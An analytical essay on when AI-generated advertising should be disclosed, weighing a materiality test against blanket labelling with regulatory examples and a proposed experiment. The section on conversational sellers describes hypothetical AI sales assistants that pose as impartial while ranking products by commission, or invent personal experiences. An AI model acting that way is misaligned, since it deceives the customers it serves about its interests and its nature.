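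A regulator's lawyer could reply that the reason does not matter, because buyers who cannot touch a coat sensibly use any clue they have, and a seller who conceals the picture's origin takes one away. That argument is persuasive if generated product pictures are often inaccurate. It is weaker against a shop whose picture is accurate, because a disclosure would then lead buyers to underestimate the coat.

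### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could test these explanations by offering every participant the same coat at the same price. They would generate two pictures of it, an accurate one checked against the cloth and one with a thicker weave than the real coat's. Each participant would see one picture, with or without a prominent "AI-generated" label, making four groups. Participants would estimate how thick the cloth was, then either buy the coat with money from the researchers or keep the money.

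Suppose that the cloth is 3 millimetres thick and that the average estimates come out like this:

| Picture | No label | "AI-generated" label |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.0 mm | 2.6 mm |
| Inaccurate | 4.0 mm | 3.6 mm |

These invented results would mean that the label had made everyone equally wary. It would not have cured the inaccurate picture, because buyers would still expect too much, and it would have harmed an honest seller, whose customers would now expect too little. An effective label would lower the estimate for the inaccurate picture to about 3 millimetres and leave the estimate for the accurate one unchanged. That is unlikely unless the label prompts people to look harder and they can see something wrong with the cloth.

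Sales figures from the four groups would not be enough to settle materiality. Dislike of AI pictures and general distrust of labels would each reduce purchases by about the same amount whichever picture people saw. To deal with this, the researchers could send half of each group a swatch of the real cloth before they decided whether to buy. Those participants would know how thick the wool was without guessing from the picture or the label.

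If the label still reduced sales of the accurately pictured coat among people holding the swatch, that would be good evidence that AI origin matters in itself. If the reduction disappeared, buyers had only been worried about the wool. Another group shown an equally prominent notice, such as "Studio image", would show how much of the effect came from having any notice.

The groups would have to be large, because detecting that a label works differently on two pictures takes about four times as many participants as detecting an equally large effect of the label overall. Online sellers can reach that many people. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes a nine-month field experiment on an Asian car-sales platform in which 152,634 users saw different versions of review summaries, attributed to AI, to a human editor or to nobody.

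But a shop could not run the coat experiment on its ordinary customers. Half of them would see a picture that exaggerates the wool, which is very likely to be deceptive whatever the purpose. The participants would have to be volunteers who know they are in a study, and the researchers would have to tell them the truth afterwards and let them return the coat.

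## Whether materiality can guide disclosure of AI-generated persuasion

An "AI-generated" label can discourage people from buying a coat that is pictured accurately, and it can fail to correct the false impression an inaccurate picture gives. Much of the advertising industry therefore opposes labeling every synthetic image. It would rather extend the materiality test that consumer law applies to the rest of an advertisement, so that whether an advertiser must disclose AI depends on what viewers would otherwise get wrong.

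### The proposal

An advertiser should disclose its use of AI when, without the disclosure, a reasonable or average member of the audience would probably form a false belief that affects their decision about whether to do what the advertisement asks. Otherwise disclosure is optional. The law of deception uses the same standard for the audience.

A notice corrects some false beliefs and leaves others in place, so the advertiser's duty depends on the belief:

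- A dragon in a coat gives nobody a false belief that matters, so the shop may leave it unlabelled.
- The luggage company's reconstruction of a real drop test needs a notice, because viewers who read "computer reconstruction" are no longer wrong about anything.
- The shop has to change a picture that thickens the coat's weave, because "AI-generated" does not correct the belief about the wool.

The proposal therefore calls for a notice in a fairly narrow range of cases. In most of them the advertiser's claims are true, and viewers are wrong only about whether a real person, place or event was in front of a camera.

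### Guidance that already comes close

The ASA published similar advice for British advertisers, *Disclosure of AI in Advertising*, in May 2025, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve (2025). It tells advertisers that Britain has no general duty to disclose the use of AI. They should ask whether the advertisement would mislead its audience if it did not mention AI and, if so, whether a disclosure would clarify the message or contradict it.

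The ASA regards many edits, such as improving the weather or swapping a facial expression, as immaterial. It thinks disclosing the use of AI could help when an influencer is AI-generated or a deepfake is only a joke. Disclosure would not make a generated picture acceptable if it exaggerates what a cosmetic does.

In January the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB, 2026), the main American trade association for digital advertising, published a voluntary framework under which advertisers label AI content only when it creates a material risk of misleading people. Under the framework, a use of AI is material if it could mislead reasonable viewers about what is "authentic, factual, or human-created". This definition is broader than the FTC's, because wrongly believing that a human made a picture may not change what a person buys.

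A second version followed in August. According to the trade news site PPC Land (2026), the test has three criteria: whether the content could deceive, whether AI affects product claims or social proof in ways that influence purchases, and whether the content departs from what people expect of ordinary production.

The IAB's examples do not always follow from its test. A retailer that generates pictures of its furniture from written prompts must label them, even if they show the furniture accurately. A drinks company that uses an authorised digital copy of a celebrity as its spokesperson does not have to label the ad, although viewers may well think the celebrity performed in it. The IAB reasons that viewers recognise a celebrity endorsement as paid advertising. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has no such exception, and the IAB tells advertisers in Europe to follow the stricter rule.

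The American law firm Loeb & Loeb describes the same idea as a spectrum. Obvious fantasy, which likely needs no disclosure, is at one end. AI images that support a specific product claim are at the other, along with advertisements covered by a statute such as New York's. Realistic scenes that suggest how well a product works without stating it fall in between.

The spectrum is useful for a first sorting, but one advertisement can belong at both ends. Clorox's advertisement combined a fantasy, the talking goldfish, with a product claim about a leaking bag. It is safer to assess the materiality of each belief separately.

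For uncertain cases, the firm suggests weighing the sophistication of the audience, the reach of the campaign, the importance of the message and the chance that a regulator, competitor or consumer will take notice. The last factor is sensible for a client to consider when assessing risk, but it does not belong in a disclosure rule, because an advertisement misleads people just as much when nobody investigates it.

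These bodies agree partly because they draw on the same work. The IAB's framework builds on the principles of the International Chamber of Commerce. According to the ICC's *Responsible AI in marketing* (2026), the use of AI does not by itself require disclosure. The Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026) recommends a risk-based approach and refers readers to a paper by the association's policy director, Konrad Shek. The ASA and the British government helped develop that guide, but most of the other contributors represent businesses that lose clicks when their ads carry AI labels.

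### The argument for it

The fullest case comes from Shek, in *Beyond Simple Labelling*, and it rests on three premises.

Labels have drawbacks. The IAB relies on the New York University experiment in which disclosure reduced clicks. Shek adds that people may stop noticing labels once most advertisements carry them. The 1998 study behind this point concerns neither AI nor labels, so it offers support only by analogy.

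Most artificial images probably don't mislead anyone about anything that affects a purchase, though nobody has measured how many do. Caroline Giegerich, who led the IAB's work, pointed out to AdExchanger that cereal advertisements use glue for milk. Artificial scenery and lighting plausibly mislead few buyers, but generated pictures of the product itself are more likely to, because a generator fills in details missing from its inputs.

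The third premise is that a suitable test already exists, backed by decades of decisions. Shek argues that a special rule for generative AI makes sense only if the technology is unique, and that an advertisement made without it can deceive people just as badly. A duty limited to AI would also leave pictures made with Photoshop or conventional computer graphics unlabelled.

If all three premises hold, labeling every synthetic image burdens honest advertisers and gives buyers little information. But the proposal mostly repeats rules that advertisers must already follow. In the United States, it is deceptive to omit information that people need to avoid a material false belief, and Reed Smith warns that a missing AI disclosure could be a misleading omission under EU consumer law. The dispute is over whether legislators should require more.

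### Speed, and who decides

Deciding case by case may be too slow for content that costs almost nothing to make. Colgate's shaving-cream commercials ran in late 1959, and the Supreme Court did not rule on them until 1965. A trader can now generate images of a workshop and a shoemaker, along with a hundred advertisements, in an afternoon. The trader behind Henry's Boots never answered the ASA. A labelling duty is quicker to enforce because an authority does not have to prove what viewers believed or how it affected their choice.

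Shek replies that fraudulent advertisers will not obey labelling rules either. That is surely right, but a simple rule also helps enforcers, since a platform can remove an unlabelled fake without studying its audience.

Regulators can combine a materiality test with the speed of a labelling law. Once they have found that a certain use of AI nearly always misleads people, they can add it to a list of prohibited practices and no longer have to prove deception in each case. The FTC did this when it banned testimonials that misrepresent whether a customer exists. Materiality still determines which uses go on the list.

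Advertisers would also be judging their own images. Under the IAB's framework, a reviewer decides whether a picture crosses the threshold and records the answer in the file's metadata, where viewers are unlikely to see it. The reviewer's employer has a financial reason to prefer "no". Advertisers may also misread the public. PPC Land reports that 82 per cent of them believed consumers felt positive about AI-generated advertisements, compared with 45 per cent of the Gen Z and Millennial consumers surveyed. These figures measure approval rather than deception, but they give reason to distrust a marketing department's guess about what viewers think.

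Advertisers already judge their own product claims, but consumer law requires them to have evidence for those claims before they publish. The same requirement could apply when they decide to leave a realistic picture unlabelled.

A small survey would often be enough. If 100 people from the intended audience see a generated video and 20 say it shows a real customer, the true share is probably between about 12 and 28 per cent, allowing for chance. That could well count as a significant minority, so a careful advertiser would not publish the video unchanged.

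### People who want to know anyway

Many people want labels regardless of what a picture shows. Shek reports a February 2025 survey of 632 British adults in which 77 per cent wanted labels on AI-generated advertisements and 46 per cent thought such advertisements unacceptable.

People may want to know that an image is AI-generated without letting it affect what they buy, and in the Vermont milk case curiosity alone did not justify a compulsory label. But in the same survey, 37 per cent said they would trust an advertisement less if they knew AI had generated it, while 47 per cent said it would make no difference. If that 37 per cent also bought less, AI origin would be material in itself, and the proposal would require a notice even on accurate pictures.

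The two sides therefore agree on the test but disagree about the facts. An experiment like the one with the coat and the swatch could settle the disagreement, and supporters of the proposal should accept the result if it goes against them. In the meantime, companies can promise these customers that they use no AI, and they will be legally accountable if they break that promise.

### Harm that no single buyer suffers

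Suppose a thousand shops publish accurate, unlabelled AI-generated pictures that look like phone snapshots. Every customer gets what they expected. But people gradually learn that a snapshot is no evidence that anything happened, and someone who photographs a real flood finds that fewer people believe her. A materiality test based on one buyer's decision cannot account for that loss, because the people who bear it bought nothing.

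A defender of the proposal can reply that visible labels might not help, because when only some pictures carry a label, people tend to regard the others as more authentic. A better reply is that a picture's origin can be recorded without a visible label. The AI Act generally requires companies that provide image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, as the European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines. The IAB wants similar metadata on every advertisement that involves AI, whether or not viewers see a label. A journalist, court or platform could then check the file.

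These records are fragile because metadata disappears when somebody takes a screenshot or saves the file again. Even so, the damage to general trust is a good reason for some duty that does not depend on materiality. A hidden mark also burdens advertisers much less than a notice on every ordinary product picture.

### Viewers who are easier to fool

A test based on the average viewer can miss the people most likely to believe a picture. The ICC advises advertisers to consider whether AI could mislead a vulnerable audience and to word any disclosure so that this audience understands it. The Advertising Association classes AI-generated content aimed at vulnerable people as high risk and recommends senior approval. Deception law also adjusts its standard when an advertiser targets a particular group.

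Online advertising complicates this because software often chooses the audience. Suppose a supplement company uses an AI-generated nurse in an advertisement aimed at all adults, and people who take her for a real nurse are more likely to click. Software that optimizes for clicks will show the advertisement to more people like them, although nobody at the company decided to target them. The company should therefore judge the advertisement by the people who received it rather than the people it intended to reach. The Commission's rule for deep fakes comes closer to this standard because it counts everyone the advertiser could expect to see the content.

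### Advertisements made for one viewer

When an advertisement uses a single picture, everyone can examine the same thing. In a campaign for Cadbury in India, the agency Ogilvy recreated the face and voice of the film star Shah Rukh Khan to make personalised videos for small businesses. According to Shek, the campaign produced 130,000 advertisements featuring about 2,000 shops. A viewer who thought that Khan had personally recommended the corner shop would have a false belief that might lead them to shop there. The materiality test is easy to apply here because the videos followed one pattern, so the same answer covers them all.

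Materiality is harder to apply when software composes each advertisement as the page loads. A clothing shop could show every visitor a coat on a generated model with the visitor's own build, on a street like theirs. Visitors may reasonably take the picture as a prediction of how the coat will fit them, but nobody at the shop has seen it, and the next visitor sees a different one.

The first version of the IAB's disclosure guidance excused personalised variants from visible labels where labelling was "operationally infeasible", which weakened the duty to disclose where human review was least likely. The second version asks advertisers to set disclosure rules for the whole system, and the software then applies them to each output.

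Rules are enough only if somebody checks the results. Suppose a system produces 100,000 pictures of the coat and thickens the weave in one out of every 200, creating 500 misleading advertisements. A reviewer who looks at 100 pictures chosen at random has about a 61 per cent chance of finding none of the misleading ones (0.995^100). With 600 pictures, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The shop would also have to keep a copy of what each viewer saw, much as the FTC made Nissan keep its unedited demonstration footage. Without those copies, neither a regulator nor a competitor could tell what the shop had claimed.

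### Sellers that talk back

Besides misleading customers about the product, a synthetic salesperson can mislead them about whether it is human and whose interests it serves. Labelling rules have concentrated on whether it is human. In the EU, the provider of a conversational system must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The IAB's second version requires the label "AI-powered" on conversational agents that simulate human interaction in advertisements.

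The Commission goes further for AI agents, which can negotiate or buy things for someone. Their designers must make them disclose both that they are artificial and whom they represent. For a shopper, the second fact is often more useful. A person who knows that an adviser is a machine may still assume that it compares products fairly, even when a shop pays for each sale the adviser generates.

The FTC's July proposal on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers rests on similar reasoning. Under the proposal, a company could not rely on a disclaimer in its terms of service, and the further its system departed from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure would have to be (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2026). The proposal concerns companies that override accurate answers, not shops with AI sales assistants. But an assistant that presents itself as impartial while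 ranking coats by commission also departs far from what its users expect.

The proposal excludes honest errors by AI systems, but a shop could not use that exclusion to defend its own advertising. If its AI assistant wrongly tells a customer that a coat is waterproof, the shop has made a false claim, whatever caused the mistake.

Materiality can still guide disclosure in a conversation, but it has to apply to the whole exchange. A customer might read "AI-powered" at the start and, ten minutes later, hear the assistant say that it "loved this coat on a trip to Norway". Most people would know a machine had done no such thing, though some might think it was repeating a real customer's experience. A notice at the start cannot cover every false belief that may arise later. The shop has to stop the assistant from inventing experiences, keep transcripts, and restate who is paying when the assistant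 makes a recommendation. Even a prompt disclosure may change little, since labelling promoted products in the chatbot experiment reduced persuasion only slightly, and the reduction was statistically uncertain.

### Votes instead of purchases

Most consumer law does not cover advertisements meant to win votes. Section 5 of the FTC Act concerns commerce, the EU directive concerns traders and products, and the CAP Code exempts advertisements whose main purpose is to influence voters. Yet the IAB's framework includes a political example, in which a campaign shows a digital copy of its candidate comforting residents at a disaster site the candidate never visited. The IAB would require a label even though the candidate authorised the copy.

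To apply the materiality test here, one would have to replace the purchase with the choice the message asks people to make, such as voting, signing a petition, joining a protest or supporting a policy. The candidate's invented visit would probably meet that test, because campaigns publish such scenes to show that a candidate cares and turns up.

That substitution creates a difficulty that advertising for coats does not. Officials can decide whether buyers care about the thickness of wool without taking sides in an election. They cannot so safely decide which political falsehoods matter to voters, since they work for governments that want to win. The test would be safer if it applied only to a few factual questions about the message itself:

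- whether the event shown took place;
- whether the person shown said or did what appears;
- who paid for the message, and whether the supporters in it exist.

Opponents and journalists would still be left to challenge exaggerated claims about a tax plan, along with most AI-written arguments. Labeling such arguments as AI-written scarcely changes how persuasive they are, and human authorship doesn't make a bad argument better.

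A rule for elections would also have to protect smaller groups than consumer law does, which would mean more labels. A misled voter helps choose a government for everyone, whereas a misled buyer mostly harms herself. If a candidate wins by 504,000 votes to 496,000, 4,001 people changing sides would have reversed the result. That is about 0.4 per cent of voters, far too few to count as a significant minority.

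Legislators have already acted without such a test. Shek notes that American state laws require labels on political advertising that uses generative AI. California also adopted wider restrictions on deceptive election content, but in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of one of those laws, AB 2839, on First Amendment grounds.

The EU's duty to disclose deep fakes covers politics as well as trade, with a lighter form of disclosure for evident satire. The EU also requires a label on AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Bird & Bird explains that publishers are exempt if a human has checked the facts and someone takes legal responsibility for the publication. For text, at least, European lawmakers evidently cared more about whether someone was accountable for the content than about whether AI wrote it.

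### Six questions

An advertiser could apply the proposal by answering these questions in order:

1. What will the people who actually receive the advertisement believe about the product, about the people and events shown, and about who is speaking?
2. Which of those beliefs are false?
3. Would a false belief probably affect the decision of a significant share of them? If not, go to question 6.
4. Could a short, true notice correct the belief without contradicting the message? If not, change the content.
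5. Will people see and understand the notice before they decide?
6. Does a labelling law require a notice anyway?

The last question is separate because labelling laws can apply to an ad that is not deceptive and fail to cover one that is. The table applies the questions to two new cases. In one, a removal firm's video shows a realistic AI-generated man standing by a van and reading out the firm's real prices. In the other, a hotel advertises its "quiet cove" with a film from which software has erased 200 sunbathers.

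| Question | The removal firm | The hotel |
|---|---|---|
| What will viewers believe? | These are the prices, and a real man is reading them | The beach is quiet |
| What is false? | The man | The beach is crowded |
| Does it affect their decision? | Probably not | Yes, guests are paying for quiet |
| Could a notice correct it? | Not needed | No, it would contradict "quiet" |
| Will people see it in time? | Not needed | A notice would not help |
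| Is there a labelling duty anyway? | Yes in New York, very likely in the EU | Not in New York, uncertain in the EU |
| Result | Add the label that the law requires | Change the film or the slogan |

Whether the removal firm's AI-generated man is a material deception depends on his script. If he only reads out the prices, he is just a spokesperson. But if he says "I'll be carrying your piano", customers may choose the firm because they like the look of the person they think will enter their home. Their false belief would then be material, and the firm should replace him with a real member of the crew.

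The hotel's case shows how much an edit's importance depends on the claim beside it. The IAB's first version gives almost the same example, a hotel that removes tourists from footage of its property, and classes it as standard editing that needs no label. The Commission also mentions removing a passer-by as a minor change, though it adds that this depends on context. New York's law does not apply because nobody in the film is synthetic.

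Both examples are reasonable for a hotel showing off its architecture, but not for one selling solitude. An "AI-edited" label in the corner would not help, since viewers might think the software had only improved the sunset. If the hotel instead used no AI and filmed the beach at six in the morning, when it really is empty, guests who arrived at noon in July would be just as misled unless the hotel disclosed the time of filming.
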